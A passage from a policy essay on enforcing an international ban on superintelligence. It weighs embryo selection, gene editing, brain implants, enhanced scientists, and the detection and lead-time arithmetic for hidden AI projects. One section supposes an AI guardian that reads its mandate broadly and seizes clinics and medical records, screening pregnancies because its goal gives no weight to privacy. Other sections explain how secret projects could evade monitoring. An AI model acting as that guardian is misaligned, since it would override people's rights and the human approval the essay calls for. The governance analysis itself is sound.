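| Herasight, as measured | 0.355 | 3.8 | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Herasight, corrected | 0.45 | 4.8 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Nucleus | 0.44 | 4.6 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 7.5 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The correction is reasonable in principle because parents care about their child's ability, not performance on one short test. But it exaggerates the gain if the test is more reliable than Herasight assumes. The company also keeps the details of its score secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and check the prediction. Nobody has followed up children whose parents selected them for intelligence.

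In practice the gain would usually be smaller, because many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos and many transfers do not lead to a birth. If the best of ten embryos fails, the second best has an expected advantage of 1.00 × s, or 4.8 points with Herasight's corrected figure.

The result for any one child is also very uncertain. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, which is roughly right, a child chosen as the best of ten by Herasight's score still has about a 23% chance of a lower IQ than the couple's average child. With the score that Lin and colleagues tested, the chance is about 41%.

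In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The company was still offering intelligence predictions in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

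### Families, ancestry and side effects

Critics doubt that the scores mainly measure the effects of genes. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites a study of scores for 813 traits in which the average score explained 1.6% of the variation, while age, sex and detailed ancestry together explained 7.5%. Scores for intelligence explain more than that average, but part of their predictive power comes from differences between families. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up variants that just happened to be common in well-off groups. Such a variant predicts IQ among strangers, but selecting an embryo that carries it does not raise the child's IQ.

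Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they share parents and a home. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 among unrelated adults, twice the figure for twins, so a company that used the figure for unrelated adults would double its claimed gain. By contrast, Herasight's score kept 88% of its strength between siblings. It is unclear why the results differ, although UK Biobank, the British health study that supplied Herasight's siblings, has unusually healthy and well-educated volunteers. Both sibling figures in the table already exclude the family effects, so the critics' point is a reason to prefer those figures but not to reduce them further.

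Scores also work worse in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build them. Herasight's score kept 66% of its strength in African American children and about 59% in East Asian American children, although the second sample had only 136 children. A gain of 7.3 points would fall to 4.8 in the first group and 4.3 in the second. Larger studies of other populations would plausibly fix this, and a government that wanted to use the method could collect the data from its own citizens.

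Variants that raise intelligence may also do harm, and geneticists have been particularly concerned about autism and anorexia. Herasight checked its score against 20 psychological traits in American children and found that children with high scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports the company's view that harmful trade-offs are rare. This is fairly reassuring for a shift of a few points, but it is weak evidence about much stronger selection, which would produce combinations of favourable variants that no living person has.

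### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

The supply of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection. A woman usually produces 10 to 20 eggs per treatment, and only some become usable embryos. If laboratories could make eggs from skin or blood cells, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. The laboratory would first turn the cells back into stem cells, which can become any tissue, and then guide them through the stages of egg development.

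In 2016 Japanese researchers made eggs from mouse skin cells and produced healthy pups, though only a few embryos in a hundred survived. Human eggs take much longer to mature and are harder to make. In 2025 a team in Oregon instead moved the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard about half of the transferred chromosomes. About 9% of the 82 fertilised eggs developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so this method would not provide hundreds of embryos cheaply.

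Conception, a Californian start-up, and Dioseve, a Japanese one, are trying to make human eggs from stem cells. No laboratory has reported a child born from such an egg. Even if they succeed, selecting the best of a hundred embryos would add only about 12 IQ points using Herasight's corrected figure, because E(n) grows slowly with the number of embryos. Laboratory-made eggs and sperm matter more for allowing repeated selection than for providing more embryos to choose from.

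### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom describe a way to go through many generations without waiting for anyone to grow up:

1. Make a number of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat, and transfer an embryo to a womb only at the end.

If each round takes six months, ten rounds take five years, while ten human generations normally take 250 years or more. The abstract of their paper, available on Radio Bostrom, predicts that selection alone will have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, while eggs and sperm from stem cells could enable "very large changes".

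With Herasight's corrected figure, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten would add 10 × 7.3 = 73 points if every round worked as well as the first. With the figure from Lin and colleagues, they would add 24. Both totals are too high, because later rounds would gain less:

- Selection uses up variation. Once every embryo carries the favourable form of a variant, there is nothing left to choose.
- Many variants in a score have no effect themselves and merely sit near one that does. Each round reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs, so the score becomes less accurate.
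- Breeding from a few embryos is inbreeding, which brings harmful variants together. A project could start with many unrelated couples to reduce this, at greater cost.

Cells kept in culture for a long time also pick up mutations and lose some of the chemical marks that control their genes. A project could read the DNA of the final embryos and discard those with obvious damage, but a defect that affects only thinking might not appear until years after birth. Nobody has completed even one round with human cells.

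### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing could in principle avoid the wait for multiple generations by changing an embryo's DNA directly. Editors such as CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, can treat some patients with a single faulty gene, but raising intelligence would require hundreds of changes.

Editing also requires more precise genetic knowledge than selection. A marker near the variant that matters is good enough for choosing an embryo, but editing the marker has no effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an editor makes 200 changes, each worth 0.2 IQ points if it hits the right variant, and that geneticists have identified the right variant 40% of the time. The expected gain is 200 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 16 points. If each edit also has a 99% chance of working cleanly, the chance that all 200 do is only about 13%. Both the genetic knowledge and the editing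 tools therefore have to improve.

Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give two further dangers: unintended changes, which the child's descendants could inherit, and mosaicism, in which only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit. Editing stem cells would avoid much of this, since a laboratory could check each batch and use only the good ones, but it would again have to turn those cells into eggs or sperm. SynBioBeta reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks editing many variants at once may be quite a few years away.

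Several companies are working on embryo editing. Preventive, in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether the technique can be made safe. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, started the same year. Both say they want to prevent inherited disease, while Bootstrap Bio has spoken more openly about eventually offering enhancement.

### The law on heritable editing

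Only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, all through the work of the Chinese researcher He Jiankui. He announced the first two, twins, in 2018. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling one gene. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the law professor Henry Greely, notes that China changed its law after the case. He Jiankui served three years in prison and has since returned to gene editing research without government support.

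Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none that expressly permitted them. The United States has no direct ban, but a clause that Congress first added to the budget in 2015 has much the same effect, because it stops the drug regulator from considering applications for trials involving such pregnancies.

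In May 2025 three organisations of gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) calls heritable editing too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cites the lack of safety evidence, the small number of patients who would need it as other treatments improve, and the lack of ethical agreement. The organisations repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies seeking to normalise the practice.

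The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. It probably slows the work, because it comes from people whose cooperation an editing project would want. But a company needs only one country that permits the procedure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

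A more important gap for a guardian is that a ban on gene editing would not cover embryo selection, however often a laboratory repeats it, because selection does not edit genes. De Araujo observes in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* that the debate over enhancement has concentrated on editing and paid less attention to embryo selection with laboratory-made eggs and sperm. Many laws also focus on editing. Britain is an exception, because its clinics may only use eggs and sperm that came from ovaries and testes.

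### Beyond the observed human range

Arguments that genetics could produce a superintelligence rely on simply adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and each has two equally common forms. A person with only the better forms would be √(2 × 10,000), or about 141, genetic standard deviations above average. The physicist Stephen Hsu has used similar arithmetic to argue that human intelligence could increase enormously.

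There is little reason to trust the sum of variants' effects far beyond the range of living people. Lin and colleagues found that their genetic scores predicted intelligence equally well at low, middle and high values, but only within that range. IQ is also a ranking, and a score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 77 billion, so there has never been a group of such people on whom to calibrate a test. A forecast that repeated selection will produce an IQ of 200 therefore describes the embryo's variants without indicating what the person could do.

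Breeders reply that they have often pushed animals far beyond their original range. When researchers raised different strains of chicken on the same feed, a 2005 meat strain weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as one from 1957. Such chickens also have more leg and heart problems, and body weight is a much simpler trait than thinking. The example makes it plausible that selection could produce many people as able as the best scientists in history, and perhaps some more able, but it is poor evidence that selection could produce a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field.

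### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the measured effects are small. In a 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues, modafinil, a drug used to treat sleepiness, improved healthy people's performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21. On an IQ scale these gains would be about 2 and 3 points, but they were mostly in attention and memory, and they last only as long as the dose. In a later experiment with difficult packing puzzles, people on such drugs tried harder but chose worse moves.

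Results for weak electrical stimulation of the brain are inconsistent. A 2015 review by Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect on thinking from single sessions of direct current. In 2022 Grover and colleagues found that four daily sessions of alternating current improved the memory of people over 65 for at least a month. That may help with ageing, but remembering longer lists of words is very different from doing better research.

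No gene therapy has measurably raised intelligence in healthy adults. Doctors would have to deliver hundreds of edits to billions of neurons, and current methods reach only a fraction of the brain. Many of the relevant genes probably act before birth or in childhood, so changing them later may have no effect.

### Two decades for each person

A selected embryo needs nine months of pregnancy and at least 20 years of growing up before it can become a researcher. The table assumes that ordinary selection starts in 2027 and that laboratory-made eggs and sperm become usable in 2035. The 2035 date is a guess needed for the calculation. The gains come from Lin and colleagues' figures and Herasight's corrected figure.

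| Method | Average gain | Laboratory work before pregnancy | Researchers aged 20 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 embryos | 2.4 to 7.3 points | none beyond IVF | 2048–2053 |
| Best of 100, with laboratory-made eggs | 4 to 12 points | under a year | 2056–2061 |
| Ten rounds of selection | less than 24 to 73 points | about 5 years | 2061–2066 |
| Editing hundreds of variants | unknown | unknown | not before the late 2050s if the moratorium holds |

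A careful project would take longer, because the researchers would want to see how the first children developed before creating many more. Money and AI could shorten the laboratory work, but they cannot do much to shorten the time children take to grow up.

Ordinary selection would have a modest effect even after the wait. If 10,000 couples of ordinary ability each chose the best of ten embryos using Herasight's score, about 50 of the children would have an IQ above 145, compared with about 14 without selection. The world already has around ten million people with IQs that high. Repeated selection is a greater concern because it might produce a few hundred people all near or above the top of the human range.

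A halt of several decades would give the first selected children time to grow up and could give repeated selection time to succeed.

### Clinics, sequencers and databases

Fertility clinics are the obvious place to enforce a ban, because every method of selection or editing ends with an embryo transfer. Most countries license their clinics, and professional bodies already oppose selection for intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for patients. Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), adds that nobody should use the test to select for nonmedical traits.

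These positions have not stopped the companies. A clinic can test embryos for ordinary chromosome faults and give the data to the parents, who then send it abroad for scoring. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British patients were doing this, although British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by predicted intelligence. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that the start-ups pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

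Sequencing is a weaker chokepoint because, although a few companies make most of the machines, thousands of hospitals and laboratories own them. Cheaper chips that read only selected genetic variants are also good enough for many polygenic scores. A guardian could require laboratories to report tests on embryos, but could not easily tell whether anyone later used the results to predict intelligence.

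Genetic databases matter most for improving the scores. Such a database needs DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. Herasight and Nucleus both relied on UK Biobank, which decides who may use its data. Restricting access could slow progress, but it would not remove existing scores, because a score made up of 7 million numbers fits in a file of about 56 megabytes, and geneticists have already published the results needed to make a weaker one.

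Strict control of all these places would also deprive people of medical benefits. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that how much screening lowers disease risk depends on how parents choose among embryos. According to Gusev's summary of such studies in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, avoiding only the riskiest embryos lowers risk by less than 10%, while choosing the safest can lower it by close to half for some diseases. A ban on scoring embryos would take that option away to prevent IQ gains too small to threaten a mandate.

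A guardian could leave ordinary embryo selection alone and watch for human eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Repeated selection depends on them, and they would also make large-scale editing much easier. Few groups have the skills to make them, and most publish their work. Infertile couples would want the technology too, so the guardian might have to license it and forbid laboratories to breed successive generations of embryos. A secret laboratory could break that rule with incubators and ordinary biological supplies, and its building would show no sign of the work. But it would need about a thousand pregnancies to produce a thousand researchers, and people to raise and educate the children. The guardian would have about 20 years to notice them. Whether a ban should cover the children themselves is a separate question.

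## Whether a ban should reach enhanced people

Bostrom thought biological enhancement could produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, meaning people clearly more able than anyone alive today but far less able than machines might eventually become. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of this part of his book, reports his view that genetic technologies might make the average person smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He considered brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, and he expected organisations to become more capable gradually.

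One enhanced person alone would probably not be a superintelligence. A member of the reading group pointed out that even someone far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because study takes time. A few hundred such people with different specialities might come much closer.

Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that people will use narrow AI to rewrite their own genes, and that each improvement will help them make the next until they reach full superintelligence. This is the usual argument for runaway AI progress, applied to people. But children take about 20 years to grow up, so four generations of improvement would take about 80 years unless gene therapy for adults starts to work.

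### What implants can do

Bostrom doubted implants because brain surgery is risky, eyes and ears already bring information into the brain very efficiently, and the brain's ability to make sense of information probably limits thinking more than the speed of input does. When his book came out in 2014, paralysed patients could type only a few words per minute with an implant.

Implants have become much faster since then. In the newer systems, electrodes record from the part of the brain that controls the mouth and tongue while the patient tries to speak, and software turns the signals into words. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, reports speeds of 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 words per minute with one of 125,000. People type about 36 words per minute on a phone and speak about 160.

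Patients can also use implants without researchers beside them. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute, and kept a full-time job. When he read words from a screen in tests, the software got more than 99% of them right.

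Other patients have had similar success. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that a woman with ALS reached about 80 characters per minute when she tried to speak aloud and 110 when she spoke silently. Paradromics (2026), an American implant company, announced that its first participant had talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*, describe paralysed people who control a computer cursor with a delay under 50 milliseconds. Hahn (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, reports that most of the electrode arrays in 14 people kept working, for up to 7.3 years.

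These devices greatly benefit people who cannot speak or move, but they restore abilities that healthy people already have. If all 125,000 words were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, so 56 words per minute would be about 16 bits per second, compared with about 45 for ordinary speech at 160 words per minute. Bostrom compared a speech implant to a microphone with speech recognition, which healthy people can buy without surgery. None of the devices made anyone better at reasoning, so his judgement still looks right.

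One online reader of the book replied that a hybrid of brain and machine could have the strengths of both. In chess, a competent player with a laptop could once beat the best players and much more powerful computers. The reader added that people take in information far faster than they can express it, so an implant that read thoughts might speed up the exchange. But the chess example doesn't clearly support implants, since a screen and keyboard were enough for the player, and chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. If a hybrid became superintelligent, most of its advantage would probably come from the AI, which a guardian could regulate without regulating the person.

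### Organisations

Bostrom argues that organisations become more capable through better communication, better incentives and less bureaucracy. Writing and printing made groups of people more capable on a huge scale. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one member doubted that organisations could become much more intelligent than they already are. Another replied that a team of people with steadily improving narrow AI has no upper limit, and a third said that the superintelligence would then come mostly from the AI.

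The third argument is convincing for organisations that rely on powerful AI. An organisation without such AI can do things that no individual could, such as build a space station, but it improves slowly and crosses no obvious threshold. A guardian that tried to stop organisations from becoming too intelligent would have to decide how good a university or company may get. Organisations matter more to a ban as places where enhanced people could work together.

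### A thousand scientists raised during a freeze

Suppose a project raises a thousand people far more able than today's best scientists while a guardian keeps AI development frozen for several decades.

These scientists could undermine the assumption that dangerous AI needs a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Suppose, as a guess, that superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with present methods. Six inventions that each saved as much as the Transformer, if their gains multiplied, would reduce that by a factor of about 140,000, to just under 10^22 FLOP. The draft agreement lets people train at that scale without approval.

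The scientists would still need experiments to find out which ideas worked. Each could legally own 16 H100s and complete a run of almost 10^22 FLOP about once a week, so together they could complete about 52,000 runs a year. The agreement would forbid this research but not ownership of the separate machines. The machines would cost about $500 million in total, so sales records might expose a project that used all of them, but a small group would need far fewer. The scientists might also find a type of AI that uses much less computation than deep learning, or solve the remaining problems of brain emulation or analog hardware.

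The ban also relies on there being few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for restricted AI research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a much smaller figure from David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory. In 2025 he estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model. Inspectors can start with people who have worked at AI companies, but the thousand scientists would have no such record and could learn the field from old papers.

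Most enhanced people would probably not want to break the ban, and some might invent better ways to enforce it. But if each of 1,000 enhanced people had an independent 0.1% chance of secretly trying to build a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Their choices would not really be independent, because people raised in one project might share a strong aversion to building AI, or the same mistaken confidence that they could do it safely.

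### Four ways to treat them

| Position | Before the scientists are born | When they are adults |
|---|---|---|
| Include enhanced people in the ban | forbid the project | watch or restrain them as possible rivals |
| Exempt them | leave the project to medical law | trust them as much as other people |
| Promote enhancement | fund the project | employ them to make AI safe |
| Regulate what people build | leave the project to medical law | apply the same AI rules to everyone |

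Few people seem to call outright for a ban to include enhanced people. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the arguments in Bostrom's book, gives the basic argument, that enhancement is an existential risk to the extent that it is a path to superintelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancing human intelligence and favours it, makes the fullest case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he sets out the arguments against his own view.

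Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large, visible training runs from theoretical research done on home computers. Enhanced people would speed up theoretical research most, because it depends on difficult ideas. It is also the hardest kind for regulators to detect. Regulation would improve less, because it takes persuasion and legwork, and most voters and officials would not be enhanced. Research on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) might also gain less than research on making AI more capable. Alignment problems are harder to divide among many people, and experiments on present systems reveal little about much more powerful ones. Countries that ignored a ban on enhancement might also ignore a ban on AI.

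This is a serious argument for stopping the project before anyone is born, but a poor one for restraining the people it produces once they are adults, because it applies equally to a naturally conceived genius.

Much of the case for exempting enhanced people from a ban comes from *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so they would not be alien in the way an AI could be. Enhanced people would also arrive slowly enough for others to notice and adapt, and would have the same rights as anyone else.

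Ordinary human motives include ambition and curiosity, which the people now racing to build superintelligence also have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is reasonable to fear a power grab by enhanced people. They expect the problem to be manageable if those people start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. A thousand people far more capable than today's best scientists might not count as "modest" enhancement. The argument for exempting enhanced people is a good reason not to treat them as enemies, but they could still build something dangerous.

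Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want to promote enhancement. They think today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely sounds right, just as alchemists could not tell whether they knew how to make gold. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might learn to recognise their own errors so well that whatever they expected to work would work. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that AI companies shut down first, because even these people might need decades to solve alignment. They regard enhancement as the most promising of several plans. In The Conversation, Bostrom also preferred that a more competent humanity oversee the move to machine superintelligence, even if superintelligence then came somewhat sooner.

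Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, uses a "reversal test" to support promoting human enhancement. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the safest. He also argues that people may have only one chance to build a superintelligence safely, so they need theory more than trial and error. If enhanced scientists were already curing diseases, the public would have less reason to want superintelligence, and a ban would be easier to maintain.

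A reader of Benson-Tilsen's second essay objected that millions of very intelligent people are alive now and almost none work on the danger from AI. Intelligence may therefore add little to good judgement about such risks. There may also be too little time for enhancement. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* accepts that dramatic enhancement is possible but doubts that a ban could hold off reckless developers for ten or twenty years.

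If the thousand scientists announced a solution to alignment, everyone else would have trouble checking it. Software can check a mathematical proof, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem describes a safe AI. They might have to end the ban largely on the scientists' word.

The draft treaties come closest to the fourth position, regulating what people build. Enhanced people fall outside their definition of AI, but the limits on chips, training and research apply to everybody. Inspectors would not need to measure anyone's intelligence or investigate how anyone was conceived. However, brilliant theorists may leave little for inspectors to see. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* therefore forbids teaching or publishing banned research, and suggests that inspectors monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people with relevant experience. A guardian might want to extend that monitoring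 to anyone able enough to learn the subject, which would treat ability itself as the threat.

For adults, the fourth position is still the best because it targets the dangerous act. A guardian could combine it with licences for repeated embryo selection, and a government could fund enhancement under the same rules.

### Policing people

To enforce a ban on enhanced people, the guardian would have to start by monitoring reproduction. It would need fertility clinics' records and might have to question pregnant women who had been abroad. Even then, it could miss children from selected embryos, because selection leaves no mark that a genetic test could find.

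The guardian could test people's ability instead. If it investigated everyone above a level that one person in a million reaches naturally, about 8,000 unenhanced people worldwide would qualify. Even if the guardian also found all thousand enhanced scientists this way, eight out of nine suspects would be innocent. Existing intelligence tests are not reliable at that level, and an enhanced person could give wrong answers on purpose.

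The ban would also target adults who used drugs, implants or gene therapy to enhance their intelligence. To find them, the guardian could demand blood tests and brain scans, or require doctors to report their patients. It might also forbid enhanced people to study computing or to work together, since a group is more dangerous than one person. Their thinking would be hardest to police, because a new algorithm starts as an idea in somebody's head.

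Much of this would conflict with human-rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects privacy, the right to found a family, freedom of association and freedom from arbitrary detention. Governments may restrict association when necessary for national security or public safety, and they may temporarily suspend some other rights in an emergency, but a ban lasting several decades would be hard to call temporary. Governments may never suspend freedom of thought.

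Children have further protection under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which forbids governments to punish them for what their parents did. Under the Convention, education should also develop each child's abilities to their fullest potential. A guardian that kept enhanced children out of good schools would violate both rules. However, of the two countries that would lead the draft agreement, China has signed but not ratified the Covenant, and the United States has not ratified the Convention.

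The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine prohibits deliberate changes to the genes of future generations, but it also prohibits discrimination against anyone because of their genetic heritage. A blocking mandate could likewise restrict a laboratory without restricting the people born from its work.

### How a guardian might read "every superintelligence"

A court asked to interpret a mandate to stop "every superintelligence" would probably conclude that its drafters meant machines, but an AI guardian might not. If the mandate defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance, whatever it is made of, it also covers a sufficiently able person or organisation.

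The guardian could seek control of clinics and medical records even if its mandate never mentioned them. Suppose it chooses whatever action makes a rival least likely, and compulsory screening of pregnancies would reduce the chance of a rival from 0.10% to 0.09%. It would order the screening, because its goal gives no weight to privacy. For the same reason, it might break up a university department or keep gifted children apart.

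Goertzel's Nanny would have been strongly inhibited from doing things that most people oppose. That might prevent it from screening every pregnancy, but it would do little to protect a thousand unpopular people, since a frightened majority could support locking them up.

The phrase "human performance" causes another problem. If it includes enhanced people, the standard rises as they improve, and an AI far beyond anyone alive in 2026 might eventually be allowed. If it refers only to people alive in 2026, more and more enhanced people could count as superintelligences.

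A safer mandate would forbid people from building or running certain computer systems, defined by comparison with human ability at a fixed date, and would state that no human being counts as a superintelligence. It would also list the methods the guardian may use and require human approval for any others. The rules could still cover a computer attached to a brain implant, but the guardian should need a very good reason to switch it off, because the patient may have no other way to speak.

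## How each route changes the scope and feasibility of a ban

A mandate that covers only what people build still needs a guardian that finds forbidden projects in time. The guardian can stop a project if

detection time + response time < lead time

Lead time is the time from a project's first observable step to its success. Detection time runs from that step until the guardian notices the project, and response time runs from then until the work stops.

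A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need 117 days of training to reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If an informant reveals it after 60 days, and inspectors need another 30 to get permission, arrive and switch it off, the guardian stops the training 27 days before it reaches the ceiling. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same model by a factor of three, training would take 39 days and finish before the informant reveals the cluster.

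A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish that training run in about three hours, too quickly for any inspector to interrupt it. The guardian would have to notice the cluster's building during construction. Whether a project passes the test therefore depends on how early the guardian starts looking and how fast the project works.

Getting permission to inspect can take up much of the response time. In the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the executive council must approve a challenge inspection, which a country cannot refuse.

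### The four routes compared

In the table, "est." marks an estimate based on published work and "guess" marks a figure with much weaker support. Every entry in the last column is a judgement. A chokepoint is a scarce input or facility that a project cannot easily do without.

| Route | Lead time | Visible signs | Chokepoints | Actors to watch | Harm to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
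| Pooled computing | a few months for a run of 10^24 FLOP (guess); unknown for superintelligence | recruitment, shared servers, internet traffic | organisers, central servers, chip sales | dozens of organisers (guess); millions of graphics card owners (guess) | low if the guardian watches organisers, severe if it searches homes |
| Neuromorphic, analog and optical hardware | 5–15 years to develop (guess), then months per training run (guess) | publications, chip orders; little heat | chip factories, including older ones | hundreds of factories and laboratories (guess) | moderate: phones, sensors, medical devices |
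| Whole brain emulation | 20 years or more (est.); about a year with superintelligent AI (est.) | thousands of microscopes, a mouse emulation | scanning facilities, large clusters | up to 5,000 researchers (est.) | high if the guardian bans brain mapping, low if it bans only whole human scans |
| Genetic enhancement | about 26 years, including 5 of laboratory work (est.) | human eggs made from stem cells, many pregnancies | stem cell laboratories, clinics, genetic databases | thousands of clinics (guess); few stem cell groups | high for fertility patients if the rules are broad |

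A guardian has less time to stop emulation or genetic enhancement than their long timelines suggest. If it took five years to notice either project and two more to react, it would still have more than a decade before the project succeeded, but it has to act well before then. It has to stop genetic enhancement during the five years of laboratory work or the pregnancy, because once the enhanced children are born, it can stop the project only by restraining people who have done nothing wrong. It has to stop emulation before the brain map is complete, because after that anyone who has the map can copy it.

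Pooled computing leaves much less time to intervene, and a pool could finish a forbidden run before anyone acted. With present algorithms, though, the result would be an ordinary language model. Developers need years to make new hardware work, and most of them publish their results, but once it is on sale a group could buy it and start training within months.

### How small failure rates add up

If n independent projects each have a probability p of escaping notice in a year, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 projects and a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The table extends the calculation to longer bans, assuming 50 projects every year.

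| Chance that each project escapes in a year | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |

A project must avoid detection until it finishes, so slow routes favour the guardian. If a project needs five years and the guardian has an independent 50% chance of finding it each year, it stays hidden throughout only about 3% of the time. However, the chances are rarely independent, since a laboratory that fooled the inspectors once can probably fool them again in the same way.

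Failures can also be correlated between projects. If all 50 use the same trick, the guardian finds either all of them or none. The chance that any escape in a year is then 1%, compared with 39% when failures are independent, but if one escapes, all 50 do. The average number of escapes is half a project a year in both cases.

A more realistic example lies between these extremes. Suppose that in one year out of 20 some new technique, such as a useful chip made in an unmonitored factory, raises each project's chance of escape to 10%. In other years the chance is about 0.5%, which keeps the average at 1%. The chance of at least one escape in a randomly chosen year is about 27%. In a bad year, the guardian should expect to miss five projects and may be unable to deal with them all even if it finds them later. A long run of good years would also make the guardian look more reliable than it is.

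The guardian cannot learn its failure rate from the projects it catches. Governments could estimate the rate by running mock secret projects and counting how many the inspectors find. If the inspectors found all 100 mock projects, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. Keeping the ten-year risk below 10% with 50 projects a year requires a failure rate below about 0.02%. Showing that the rate is that low would take roughly 15,000 tests without a miss, which is hardly practical. Nobody could therefore show in advance that a guardian was good enough, although tests could reveal that it was bad.

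### Displacement and combination

So far we have treated the number of projects as fixed, but a ban would change what people work on. The annotated draft treaty warns that banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop new kinds of AI that fall outside the ban's definitions.

The risk that remains after a guardian closes the AI training route depends on how the closure affects the other routes, as well as on their original chances of success. In the earlier invented example, four other routes each had a 5% chance, for a total risk of about 19%. If money and talent then moved to those routes and doubled their chances to 10% each, the total would rise to 34%. If losing new AI tools halved their chances instead, the total would fall to about 10%.

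Money could move quickly to other routes. If a ban freed $300 billion a year, 1% of it would pay for Schons's fly or fish emulation 30 times over. People would move less easily, because someone who designs data centres cannot immediately build microscopes. Many AI investors also want a return within a few years and would have little interest in children who might become scientists in 2055. Money and people are therefore likely to move mostly to new algorithms and new chips, which use similar skills and promise earlier profits.

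Routes can also combine. Neuromorphic chips could make a brain emulation harder to detect, and either enhanced scientists or brain research could produce an algorithm that runs on a legal number of ordinary chips.

Combining routes makes the lead time harder to judge. If a project spends 26 years raising scientists, who then find an algorithm that needs only 10^22 FLOP, training takes about a week on 16 H100s. That is too short for an inspector to stop the project if monitoring begins with the training run. Monitoring from the embryo laboratory onward would mean treating ordinary fertility research as the first stage of an AI project. The most useful time to intervene may be when a group starts testing the new algorithm, though small tests are also hard to detect.

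### Faster research and slow biology

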